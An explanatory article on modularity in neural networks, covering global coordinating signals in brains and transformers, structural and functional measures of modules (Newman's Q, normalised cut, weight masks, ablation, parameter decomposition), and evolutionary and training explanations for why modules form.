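# Modular Neural Networks Coordinated by Global Signals

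## What does it mean to coordinate modules without a central controller?

In a modular neural network, the units form groups, each of which has a recognisable job and does most of its computation internally. The groups must still act together for the network to produce one sensible output. An engineer can arrange this by adding a component that directs the rest. The groups can also coordinate without a director if each runs on its own local information and a few signals reach all of them at once. Brains seem to work partly like this. It is an open research question whether large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do too.

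*Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey of the field, finds no universally agreed definition of modularity. The definitions share only the idea that one can break a modular thing down into sub-entities, its modules. But one can break anything down into pieces, so this idea is too weak to distinguish modules from the two halves of a network cut at random.

### Near-decomposability

Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, illustrated a stricter idea in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) with a building whose outside walls let no heat through. Thick walls divide the building into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, then after a few hours those within any one room are at nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at one temperature.

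Write r_ij for the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of difference between them. If the cubicles are all alike, the temperature T_j of cubicle j changes at the rate

dT_j/dt = Σ_i r_ij (T_i − T_j)

The coefficient r_ij is large for neighbours in the same room, small for neighbours separated by a room wall, and zero for cubicles that share no wall. If we list the cubicles room by room, the large coefficients form square blocks along the diagonal of the table, and every coefficient outside the blocks is at most some small number ε. Simon calls such a system "nearly decomposable".

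A hypothetical example shows how much this separates the time scales. Two rooms have two cubicles each, with a coefficient of 1 per hour between cubicles in the same room and 0.01 per hour between each cubicle and its neighbour through the wall. A temperature difference inside a room then shrinks by about 63% every half hour, while a difference between the rooms takes about fifty hours to shrink as much.

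As a result, each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends only on their aggregate behaviour in the long run. For example, once the temperature within a room has evened out, a single reading is enough to determine how the room affects neighbouring rooms.

Simon compared the cubicle walls to departmental boundaries in an organisation, where most people deal regularly with only a few others. A module, then, is a group of units that interact more with each other than with the rest of the network and that serve an identifiable function. The table of coefficients covers only the interactions, so someone has to establish the function separately, and the two may not match. Structural modularity is separation visible in the connections between units, while functional modularity is separation visible in which units matter for which tasks. In an office, for example,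 the floor plan shows the walls, but it may take a week of observation to find that the payroll staff sit in three different rooms.

Two further properties, locality and independence, are easily confused. Locality is the degree to which a module's computation depends only on its own state and inputs. Independence is the degree to which one can change the module, remove it or use it alone without altering what the others do. An accounts department that works entirely from its own ledgers has high locality but low independence, because if it closes, nobody gets paid and the other departments stop working. A staff newsletter has low locality, since it draws on news from every department, but it is highly independent because nobody's work would suffer without it. A blunt way to test independence is ablation, which means removing or neutralising a part and seeing what fails.

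### A manager, a telephone and a loudspeaker

The structure described so far doesn't determine which part, if any, is in charge. Simon used "hierarchy" for any system of parts within parts, explicitly including systems in which no part is subordinate to another. The office could coordinate its departments in at least three ways.

A modular network could have a central controller, a component that decides which modules run and what each one does. A good controller can consider the whole task before assigning parts of it. But it has to know enough about every module to assign work sensibly, and all work is held up when the controller is slow or wrong.

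The departments could instead telephone each other. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024) call this a pairwise architecture in *A Case for AI Consciousness*. It needs no boss, but n departments have n(n − 1)/2 possible lines between them. Ten departments have 45, and a hundred have 4,950. Each caller must also know whom to call. Simon pointed out that a person can carry on only one conversation at a time, although this doesn't limit how many people can receive a mass communication.

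The building could instead have a loudspeaker that announces, "The lifts are out of order until noon." Reception sends visitors to the stairs, the post room leaves the heavy parcels on the ground floor, maintenance rings the engineer, and accounts carries on as before, all without anyone assigning these tasks. A global signal reaches many or all modules, and each module's response depends on its own state and what it has learned. Broadcast is the sending of the same content to many modules at once. Its main advantage is that the sender need not know who needs the message. *Global Workspace Dynamics* (Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy, 2013) gives the example of a fire alarm, which has to go to everyone because nobody can fully work out beforehand who will need to respond.

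Loudspeakers have drawbacks too. Only one announcement can go out at a time, everyone has to listen, and two departments may both call the engineer, or neither may. A loudspeaker is also in some tension with near-decomposability, because it strongly links every room to every other. Simon met a version of this problem in economics, where consumption has strong links to most other sectors, and he loosened the definition slightly to allow for this. A similar loosening seems necessary here. The departments stay separate in a useful sense as long as the announcements carry little information compared with the talk inside the rooms.

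### Content, gain and learning signals

The lift announcement is a content signal because it gives the departments information about a specific fact. A gain signal changes how strongly or in what mode modules respond, without carrying specific content. An example would be a red lamp in every room that comes on in deadline weeks, when people work faster and drop whatever is marginal. A learning signal bears on how modules should change. For example, the loudspeaker might give one number at the end of each month, the amount by which income beat or missed the forecast. Each department would then have to work out which of its own habits helped or hurt.

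The best-known proposal for a content signal in the brain is global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars put forward in 1988 as a theory of consciousness. It holds that many specialist modules run unconsciously in parallel and compete to write to a shared workspace of limited capacity that all of them can read. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini distinguish the uptake of information into the workspace, its processing there, and its broadcast back to the modules. According to the theory, a person is conscious of whatever is in the workspace. Binocular rivalry illustrates the workspace's limited capacity. When an experimenter shows inconsistent pictures to a viewer's two eyes, the viewer sees first one and then the other, never both together.

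Baars and colleagues estimate that the workspace holds one to four unrelated items and that a broadcast lasts roughly 100 to 200 milliseconds. In their view, the workspace has no fixed location. Any region of the cortex or the thalamus, a deep brain structure that exchanges signals with the cortex, can win the competition and become the source of the next broadcast. In principle, then, there is a bottleneck but no permanent controller. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini write that attention ultimately controls uptake into the workspace, which may make attention a central controller. That depends largely on whether attention is a separate component or just a name for the outcome of the competition. The architecture can be useful even if the theory is wrong about consciousness, and researchers have since trained artificial networks with a built-in workspace.

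The standard examples of global signals that control gain and learning are neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how neurons respond or how their connections change. Gain is the slope of a unit's response to its input. In a simple model unit, the output is 1/(1 + e^(−gx)), where x is the net input and g is the gain. Raising g from 1 to 3 increases the output from 0.73 to 0.95 when x is 1 and decreases it from 0.27 to 0.05 when x is −1. A signal that raises gain therefore makes active units more active and quiet units quieter, without carrying any information about which units are which.

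Noradrenaline, also known as norepinephrine (NE), may coordinate the brain's modules without a central controller. It comes mainly from the locus coeruleus (LC), a small cluster of neurons that supplies most of the central nervous system. *Topographic structure and function of locus coeruleus noradrenaline neurons* (Su, Kosillo and colleagues, 2026) reports only about 1,500 of these neurons in the mouse. The 2017 article *Could LC-NE-Dependent Adjustment of Neural Gain Drive Functional Brain Network Reorganization?* describes a theory by Aston-Jones and Cohen in which noradrenaline sharpens responses to relevant stimuli and helps an animal switch between exploiting a known source of reward and exploring for a better one. Artificial networks can also have gain signals like this.

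Dopamine is the usual example of a learning signal. Reinforcement learning, the study of learning by reward, uses a quantity called the reward prediction error:

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

Here r is the reward just received, V is the reward the learner expects from a state onward, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. A positive δ means things went better than expected. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) recounts that Schultz, Dayan and Montague showed in the 1990s that 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons they recorded in macaques followed this pattern. These neurons fired more at an unexpected reward, less when an expected reward did not come, and at their usual rate when a fully expected reward arrived.

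That evidence is correlational, but there is also causal evidence. An animal that already knows one cue predicts food learns almost nothing about a second cue presented alongside it, because it already expects the food. Steinberg and colleagues used light to stimulate dopamine neurons in rats during this kind of training, and the rats did learn about the second cue.

Neither noradrenaline nor dopamine is a fully global signal. Su and colleagues traced 132 noradrenaline neurons in full and found that each projected mostly to one part of the nervous system, such as the cortex or the spinal cord. The neurons that project to the cortex also carried reward prediction errors, so noradrenaline does more than set gain. Bouchard, Boutin and colleagues (2026), in *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals*, found that dopamine release in the striatum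 mostly tracked prediction error, while release in the medial prefrontal cortex and the amygdala depended more on the intensity of the stimulus. Content, gain and learning are better thought of as roles than as substances, because one chemical can play several roles and play them differently in different regions.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, from 2020) then revises these vectors in sequence, and the model uses the last token's final vector to predict the next token.

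In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. At any depth, the stream is therefore the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. The stream itself does no processing. A layer's output stays in it for later layers to read unless one of them cancels that output by adding its negative.

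Each layer has two halves. The attention half contains a number of attention heads, which run in parallel and move information between tokens. For the token at position i, a head computes a weight A_ij for each position j up to and including i, and adds to the stream

W_O W_V Σ_j A_ij x_j

where x_j is the stream at position j and the matrices W_V and W_O fix what the head reads and how it writes. In "the lift stopped because it was overloaded", a head might carry information from "lift" to "it".

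The other half is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. An MLP neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a non-linear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, back to the stream. An MLP typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so space in the stream is scarce.

The residual stream resembles a broadcast in that every later layer can read it, though each token position has its own stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that layers can also send different information to different layers by using different subspaces (sets of directions) of the vector, which is closer to private communication. The architecture allows both, and only experiments on trained models can show which happens.

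Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Some or all of their layers have many separate MLPs, called experts, instead of a single one, along with a small component called a router. For each token, the router scores every expert based on the residual stream, passes the token's vector to the few experts with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs, usually weighted by score. This lets the model have far more parameters than it uses on any one token. *Modularity as a Means for Complexity Management in Neural Networks Learning* (2019) cites a 1994 version of this idea by Jordan and Jacobs, in which a gating network selects among the outputs of several expert networks. The name "expert" does not imply that a component specialises in a subject such as law or chemistry.

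### Is a router a central controller?

Whether modules are coordinated without a central controller depends on what counts as a controller, and one popular definition is too broad to settle the question. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (Sodhani, Faramarzi and colleagues, 2022) describes a modular network as a set of modules M plus a controller C, also called a "router". The controller takes the input x, perhaps with a description of the task, and returns an arrangement of the modules, z = C(x, metadata, M). An ordinary network with a fixed order of layers counts as a special case with a hard-coded controller, so finding a controller in a network means little under this definition.

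On the narrower definition, a central controller decides which modules run and what each one does. A router chooses which experts run but doesn't instruct them. It is also not obviously central, because each mixture-of-experts layer usually has its own router. Each router selects a few experts for one token at a time, using the vector at that token's position, and has no plan for the computation as a whole.

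The router in a mixture of experts does resemble a central controller in some ways. An expert the router doesn't select cannot run on that token, whereas a module that receives a global signal responds or not according to its own state. Training also adjusts all the routers together, so their small decisions could add up to something like a plan. "Local dispatcher" seems a fairer description than "central controller", but a mixture of experts is not a clear example of coordination by global signal either.

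### Two separate questions

Whether a network has modules and whether those modules use a global signal are separate questions. A network can have well-separated modules without a global signal, or the reverse. It can also have both without the signal affecting the modules, so the presence of a global signal doesn't show that the modules use it.

Researchers also use different experiments to look for modules and global signals. They test for modules by disturbing one part of the network and measuring how much of the rest changes. To test for a global signal, they change the signal and check whether many parts respond, each in its own way. Finding one does not establish whether the network also has the other.

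## How are the locality and independence of modules measured?

To find modules in a trained neural network, a researcher has to propose a division into groups and then check how separate the groups are, because nobody set the boundaries in advance. Structural measures check this from the connection weights alone. They take little compute and mostly measure locality, since a group with few connections to the rest of the network can depend on little outside itself. Functional measures require running the network, often with parts removed, and independence is hard to establish without them.

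### Newman's Q

The obvious score for a division is the fraction of links that fall inside groups, but a single group containing every unit would get a perfect score. Newman and Girvan fixed this in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks* by subtracting the fraction one would expect by chance. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, explains that a good division has fewer links between groups than expected, which is different from merely having few. The score is

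Q = Σ_c [L_c/m − (d_c/2m)²]

The sum runs over the groups c. The whole network has m links, and L_c of them have both ends in group c, so the first term, L_c/m, is the fraction of links inside the group. The second term is approximately the fraction expected if every link were cut in half and the halves were rejoined at random. A unit's degree is the number of links it has, and d_c is the total degree of the units in c. Group c therefore has d_c of the 2m halves, and the chance that both ends of a link fall in c is about (d_c/2m)².

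Suppose a network has eight units in two groups of four, and each unit is linked to the other three in its group, so each group has 6 internal links. If one link joins the groups, m and each d_c are 13, which gives Q = 2 × [6/13 − (13/26)²] ≈ 0.42. With four links between the groups, m and each d_c are 16, and Q falls to 0.25. If all eight units are linked to one another, 16 of the 28 links run between the groups, and Q is about −0.07.

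Newman and Girvan write that networks with strong communities typically have a modularity score, Q, between 0.3 and 0.7. Silva, Albeshri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robustness modularity in complex networks* that Q can also be fairly large for divisions of random networks that have no communities, so a score in that range is little evidence of communities by itself.

Maximising Q can also miss small groups. In *Resolution limit in community detection*, Fortunato and Barthélemy describe a ring of 30 groups, each made of five fully linked units, with one link between neighbouring groups. The natural division into 30 groups has a Q of 0.876, but merging neighbours into 15 pairs raises it to 0.888. In general, in a network of m links, maximising Q can merge two such groups if each has fewer than about √(m/2) internal links. For a network with 200 million links, that threshold is 10,000.

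Researchers still use Q, for example to score recurrent networks in *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026). It works less well on layered networks, whose units connect only to adjacent layers. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) found that a standard Q-maximising search wrongly split up modules in small networks that had learned to navigate a grid. They added a simpler score, isolation, the share of a module's total connection weight that stays inside the module. In the eight-unit example, isolation is 0.86 with one link between the groups, 0.6 with four, and 0.27 with every possible link. They also checked whether the groups found from the weights matched groups of units with correlated activity.

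### Normalised cut and shuffled weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, tested whether ordinary image classifiers fall into clusters without anyone designing them to. They treated each neuron as a node and the absolute value of each weight as the strength of a link. They then scored divisions by the normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = Σ_c W(c, rest)/vol(c)

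Here W(c, rest) is the total strength of the links leaving group c, and vol(c) is the total strength of all links at the group's units, counting internal links twice. A low n-cut means the groups are well separated. In the eight-unit example, the n-cut is 0.15 with one link across the boundary, 0.5 with four and 1.14 with sixteen.

Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the probability that a link leads out of its group, when a group is picked at random and then one of the link ends in it is picked, with stronger links more likely. This probability is 8%, 25% and 57% in the three cases.

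Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is intractable for large networks, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, an approximate method based on the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the links, to divide each network into 12 groups. To judge whether a network's n-cut was unusual, they shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and clustered every shuffled copy. Shuffling keeps the same weights in each layer but randomizes their arrangement.

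One set of networks learned to recognise handwritten digits with dropout, which silences random units during training, and pruning, which deleted 90% of the weights. Their average n-cut was 8.35, against 9.25 for the shuffled copies, and each of the five networks had a lower n-cut than all 50 of its own shuffles. Dividing the averages by 12 shows that about 70% of the link strength at a typical group still led out of it, compared with 77% after shuffling, so the separation was modest.

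The gap was even smaller in ResNet-50, a large image classifier, at 4.125 against 4.185. The network's score was still far outside the range of the shuffles, which hardly varied. It can therefore be nearly certain that a network is more clusterable than chance, even when the difference is small.

The results also depended on the type of network and the settings. None of the small convolutional networks beat all their shuffles after pruning. When Filan and colleagues repeated some of the digit and clothing experiments with two groups instead of 12, no network beat all its shuffles. But the score does seem to track learning. Networks trained on 60,000 random images with random labels, which they could not memorise, were no more clusterable than their shuffles. When the set was small enough to memorise, all ten networks trained without dropout beat all their shuffles.

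*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) estimates the number of modules from the eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian, a matrix with the units' degrees on the diagonal and minus the link strengths elsewhere. A network in k disconnected pieces has exactly k eigenvalues equal to zero, and weak links between the pieces raise all but one of these slightly. For the eight units with one joining link, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.35, 4 (five times) and 5.65. The largest gap comes after the second eigenvalue, which indicates two modules.

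### Why the weights can mislead

Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number c multiplies its output by c. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c therefore changes the structural scores without changing the function the network computes.

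Q and n-cut can both rate two halves of a network as almost perfectly separate even when the second half depends entirely on the first. In one example, an input x feeds a ReLU h₁, which feeds a ReLU h₂, which feeds the output y, and all three weights equal 1. Splitting this chain in the middle gives a Q of 0.17 and an n-cut of 0.67. Changing the weights to 10, 0.01 and 10 leaves the output the same for every input, but it raises Q to 0.50, the most that two groups can reach, and lowers the n-cut to 0.001.

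When Filan and colleagues trained networks to be more clusterable, they addressed this loophole by rescaling the weights after every step so that the vector of each hidden unit's incoming weights and bias had a length of √2. This prevents a network from lowering its n-cut by rescaling alone, but the fixed length is a convention, and another convention could give a different score.

Structural scores computed from weights also don't account for the data the network processes. A strong connection has no effect if its source unit is never active, and even a weak one can change the output when a decision is close. A structural score is best treated as a reason to run an experiment on a group of units.

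### Learned weight masks

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, look for modules by function from the start. They train a network on a whole task and freeze its weights. Then they give each weight a probability of being kept, initially 0.9, and train only these probabilities on one subtask, with a penalty for keeping weights. This produces a binary mask that keeps or removes each weight, and the kept weights form a subnetwork that performs the subtask. The mask has to be binary because intermediate values could rescale the weights and create a function that the original network didn't have.

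They mask weights instead of units because a unit may do little more than pass along signals for several computations. Two subtasks can use the same unit but different weights.

In one experiment, the network received two pairs of two-digit numbers and had to add each pair, keeping the last two digits of each sum. Using only the weights selected for the first pair, an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) scored 100% on that pair and 1% on the other, the level expected from guessing. With those weights removed and the rest kept, it scored 2% on the first pair and 100% on the second. Removing the weights for the second pair instead gave 99% on the first pair and 2% on the second.

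This is good evidence of both locality and independence, because each part did its job without the other's weights and removing either part barely affected the other. The separation was less clean in a feedforward network, where removing one pair's weights reduced accuracy to about 20% on that pair and to between 92% and 94% on the other.

However, the LSTM had learned addition twice, which shows that separate parts can be duplicates. Csordás and colleagues had designed the task to test whether a network would reuse one adder for both pairs. In their experiments, sharing depended more on whether two operations had the same inputs and outputs than on whether they were the same operation.

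Searching for a mask is a kind of training, so the search could assemble a subnetwork that performs the subtask even though the full network does not rely on it. Removing the selected weights from the full network tests for this. If the network relies on those weights, it should then fail at the subtask.

### Overlap and attribution

One can measure the overlap between the sets of weights or units that different tasks need. Csordás and colleagues use two ratios. Intersection over union divides the number of shared weights by the number that at least one of the two tasks needs. Intersection over minimum divides the number of shared weights by the size of the smaller set.

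The choice between intersection over union and intersection over minimum matters when the sets differ in size. In one of their experiments, multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. If multiplication had also used every addition weight, intersection over union would have been only about 0.26, while intersection over minimum would have been 1. Intersection over union can therefore be low even when one task uses all of the other's weights.

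Overlap also needs a chance baseline. Suppose a researcher ranks units by their importance to each of two tasks and keeps the top 10% for each. If the rankings are unrelated, the two sets would share about 1% of all units and together contain about 19%, giving an intersection over union of about 0.05. An observed value of 0.05 would be evidence that the sets are unrelated, and only a value well below it would suggest that the tasks systematically rely on different units.

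Ranking millions of units by removing them one at a time takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use attribution instead. A common version estimates the effect of removing a unit by multiplying its activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that activation. One backward pass through the network gives this estimate for every unit.

Attribution estimates of a unit's effect can be badly wrong. Suppose the output is the smaller of 1 and a, and a unit sets a to 2. A small change in a has no effect, so the gradient and the attribution are both zero. But removing the unit sets a to 0, which lowers the output from 1 to 0. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) warn in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that attribution methods are often poor approximations of causal importance. These methods are most useful for choosing which units to test by actually removing them.

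### Ablation and double dissociation

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested whether clusters like those of Filan and colleagues had specific functions. They call a cluster important if silencing it lowers the network's accuracy, and coherent if its neurons respond to related features of the input. They compared each cluster with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer, so that a large cluster wouldn't look important just because of its size.

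Hod and colleagues found more unusually important clusters than chance would predict, but the typical cluster was not always more important than a random group. On their scale from 0 to 2, where 1 means about as important as random groups, clusters based on the weights averaged 1.2 in VGG-16, a large network, and 0.68 in a smaller related network.

A single artificial image could usually excite a whole cluster of neurons more strongly than a random group, which suggests that the neurons in a cluster detect related things. But silencing a cluster rarely hurt performance on one class of image much more than on the others. The method finds groups worth studying but doesn't identify what they do.

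The most informative result for measuring independence is a double dissociation, in which removing part A harms only task 1 and removing part B harms only task 2. The figures in this table are invented.

| Part removed | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 92% |
| A | 41% | 90% |
| B | 94% | 38% |
| C | 50% | 47% |
| Random units, as many as in A | 93% | 90% |

Removing A lowers performance by 54 points on task 1 and 2 points on task 2, and removing random units also lowers task 2 by 2 points. This row alone would not show that A specialises in task 1, because task 1 might be more sensitive to any serious damage. The row for B makes that explanation unlikely, since removing B greatly lowers performance on task 2 but not on task 1. Removing C harms both tasks, but the table cannot show whether C does something both tasks need or its removal just disrupts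 everything downstream.

The table also does not show whether A is local. A may need C's output to work at all, just as an accounts department needs electricity. A small drop would not always mean that a part is idle, because another part may take over its work when it is removed.

The details of the ablation can also change the result. Setting a part's output to zero may give the rest of the network a value it never receives in normal operation, and that unusual value may cause the harm, rather than the missing information. Replacing the output with its average over many inputs often disrupts the network less. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) reports that, for most of the expert groups tested in one large language model, the conclusion depended on the metric, the text or the statistical treatment.

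### Why decoding is weaker evidence

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as the language of a text, from the activations inside a network. If a probe succeeds on a module's activations, the information is present there, but this doesn't establish that the module handles language identification.

A probe can detect information that the rest of the network doesn't use. Suppose the module outputs two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the rest of the network uses only h₁. If h₂ takes different values for French and English text, a probe can identify the language perfectly from h₂, but changing h₂ has no effect on the network's output.

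A part's activity can also be a poor guide to its effect. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) note that a component may interact strongly with the activations in its layer, but other components may later suppress its effect. They therefore score activity and causal importance separately. To show that a network uses some information, a researcher has to change that information and see the output change accordingly. One way to do this is activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with one from another input.

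A part that works alone is stronger evidence of a module than a cluster or a successful probe, because a cluster may have no function and the network may not use the information a probe finds. If a part still does its job after a researcher removes the rest of the network, it must contain everything the job requires except its inputs. This means little unless the part is small, since the whole network passes the test trivially. The rest of the network should also fail at the job when the part is removed.

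### Modules that are not groups of neurons

All these tests can miss a module if the researcher divides the network into the wrong kind of pieces. Suppose one neuron carries a + b and another carries a − b, where only task 1 needs a and only task 2 needs b. Both neurons respond to both quantities, so removing either neuron harms both tasks. But half the sum of the two activations is a, and half their difference is b, so removing one of these combinations harms only one task.

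*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) makes this argument in general terms and looks for modules among subspaces, or sets of directions in the space of activations. There are so many possible directions that a search may find some that look separate by chance. The paper therefore tests each proposed division by ablation, measuring the harm to the intended function and to other functions.

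Parameter decomposition divides up the weights instead of the activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) set out the aim of splitting a network's parameters into components that add up to the original, are individually simple, and are mostly unnecessary on any given input. The first version was too expensive for large networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* made it cheaper by writing each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices:

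W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

Each piece measures how much of its input lies along one direction, V_c, and writes a proportional amount along another, U_c. For every input, a small trained network assigns each piece a causal importance g_c between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies each piece by a random number between g_c and 1, and training pushes the output to stay the same. This multiplication leaves a piece with an importance of 1 unchanged but can shrink a piece with an importance of 0 by any amount. A penalty on the importance values keeps the number of necessary pieces low.

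The random multipliers test many combinations of removals, which matters because pieces can cancel each other out. If one piece adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it. A test that only removed them together would wrongly classify both as unnecessary.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced some of the random multipliers with ones an optimiser chose to do as much damage as possible, and applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model needed an average of 205, or 2.1%, at each token position. The pieces in the attention layers typically spanned several heads, so the parts engineers build into a transformer do not necessarily each do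 a distinct job.

The decomposition is still rough. When the model ran on only the pieces with an importance above zero, it predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training compute. After the optimiser had searched for damaging removals for 20 steps, the predictions were moderately far from the original's, with a KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities) of 0.83. After 160 steps, the divergence was 25. The decomposition is therefore far from completely robust to such attacks, though Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that complete robustness is desirable.

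These pieces are also much smaller than modules. A network that uses 2% of its pieces at a time might have a few stable groups of pieces that are active together, or it might use a different combination for every token, so that each piece is eventually active with most of the others. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a way to cluster the pieces into larger components but rarely used it, since they could usually interpret the pieces one by one. Finding modules this way would require forming the larger groups and then testing whether each can run alone or be removed without disturbing the rest.

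## Why do modules form during evolution or training?

Many different networks can usually solve a given task, but only a tiny fraction of them are modular, so modularity needs explaining whether it arose through evolution or training. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* divides the explanations into two classes. Either selection favours modularity for an advantage such as robustness or faster adaptation, or modularity is a side effect of some other process. A simpler possibility is that the task itself has separate parts and the network learns that division.

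### Is a modular task enough?

If an output depends on only one input, links from the other inputs to that output are useless, so one might expect training to remove them, and there is some evidence that it does. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* cites an earlier finding that feedforward networks trained on several tasks became more modular as their performance improved. The LSTM with two separate adders in Csordás and colleagues' experiment is another example.

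But a network can keep useless links if their effects cancel. *Modular connectivity* tested this on a fully modular task with four inputs and four outputs, where each output was a different nonlinear function of one input. Under ordinary training, a network with three hidden layers of 32 units learned the functions but did not keep their connections separate. Such a network can mix the inputs in its early layers and undo the mixing later, and there are far more ways to do this than to keep four channels apart.

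Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of the squared weights, doesn't discourage a network from mixing different signals in the same hidden units. Suppose a network has to pass on two numbers, a and b. It can give each number its own hidden unit, using four weights of 1. Or it can put (a + b)/√2 in one unit and (a − b)/√2 in the other, then recover a and b by adding and subtracting, using eight weights of size 1/√2. The squared weights add up to 4 in both cases, so the penalty is the same.

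What did separate the four functions was a particular kind of noise during training. The experimenters added random noise to each unit's output h, with a variance proportional to |h|^α. When α was 0, every unit had equally strong noise and the connections stayed mixed. When α was 1, which resembles the firing of real neurons, or 2, the units formed four clusters. A penalty without any noise had much the same effect:

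penalty = Σ w_ji² |h_i|^α

Here h_i is the activity of unit i, and w_ji is its weight to unit j in the next layer. If α is 0, the penalty no longer depends on activity and reduces to weight decay, which explains why constant noise failed. With α at 2, mixing channels seems to incur a large penalty. When the task required combining two of the four channels, the network combined them in a single layer and kept the channels separate in all the others.

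This remedy has limits. Units whose output levels off at high inputs separated much less than ReLU-like units did, and strong noise reduced accuracy. The amount of data needed also grows exponentially with the number of channels. To learn that an output ignores an input, the network needs examples close enough together to estimate the slope in every direction. *Modular connectivity* puts the requirement at roughly

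N ≈ βD(L/Δ)^D

where D is the number of inputs, L the range of each input, Δ how close the examples must be, and β an allowance for error. If Δ is a tenth of L, going from two inputs to four multiplies the requirement by 200. A learner that already knew the channels were separate would avoid this cost. The paper suggests that evolution pays it on behalf of brains, many of whose modules form before or soon after birth.

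### Goals that change but share parts

Evolution also differs from most training in that its goals keep changing. In 2005, Kashtan and Alon proposed that modules evolve when successive goals combine the same sub-goals in different ways. They called these modularly varying goals. For example, a network with an eight-pixel "retina" might first have to report whether there are objects on both the left and the right, and later whether there is an object on at least one side. Detecting each object remains useful, and only the rule for combining the answers changes. In simulations, networks evolved under goals like these became modular and adapted quickly, while those evolved under a fixed goal did neither.

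A network with separate left and right detectors can switch goals by changing only the part that combines them, while a network without this separation may need changes throughout. Kashtan and Alon suggest that repeatedly switching goals moves a population to a region of the space of possible networks where good solutions to each goal lie close together, and that networks there are modular.

Changing conditions can rule out mixed solutions. For example, a hypothetical network must copy two inputs to two outputs, and its first output is ax₁ + bx₂. In one environment both inputs are always 1, so any a and b that add up to 1 will work, including a half each. In another, the inputs are 1 and −1, so a − b must equal 1. Only a = 1 and b = 0 work in both, so the first output must not depend on the second input. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo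 and colleagues, 2009) explains, with a model simple enough to solve exactly, why modules appear and why changing goals can speed up evolution.

It is less clear how often these conditions occur in nature. Bacteria whose environments change more often have more modular metabolic networks, which is some evidence that they do occur. But this is a correlation, and nobody knows how many environments change in a modular way, or fast enough to produce modules.

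Changing goals can also fail to produce modules. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, simulated gene networks had to match targets that alternated over time. No combination of settings increased modularity, even when only half the genes took part in the contest. An earlier simulation by Espinosa-Soto and Wagner did produce modules, but it selected for two partly overlapping targets at once and differed in several other ways.

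### The cost of connections

An animal has to grow and maintain the nerve fibres that connect its neurons, use energy to send signals along them, and wait for the signals to arrive. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) tested whether these burdens alone could produce modules while the goal stayed the same. Their networks had to detect whether the eight-pixel retina showed an object on both sides, and each network received all 256 possible patterns.

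Clune and colleagues evolved networks under two selection regimes, running each 50 times for 25,000 generations. In one regime, selection depended only on the share of correct answers. In the other, it also favoured a low connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. This second criterion applied only 25% of the time, so performance still mattered more. The researchers then took networks that had reached perfect performance and measured how many generations these networks needed to adapt to a new goal.

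| Measure | Performance only | Performance and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity, Q (median) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Correct answers (median) | 98% | 100% |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Generations to switch from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to switch from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

To see why this happened, Clune and colleagues searched for the best network at every combination of modularity and amount of wiring. They found networks that performed perfectly at both high and low modularity, so selection for performance alone did not favour modular ones. But the high-performing networks with the least wiring were modular. Selection for less wiring therefore pushed populations towards modularity, and fast adaptation was a by-product.

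The effect does not depend on exactly how connection cost is measured. Counting connections instead of measuring their length gave similar results, as did scrambling the positions of the inputs. Combining a connection cost with modularly varying goals gave more modularity than either did alone. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* describes a related effect in simulated gene networks, where having few connections strengthened modularity produced by other causes.

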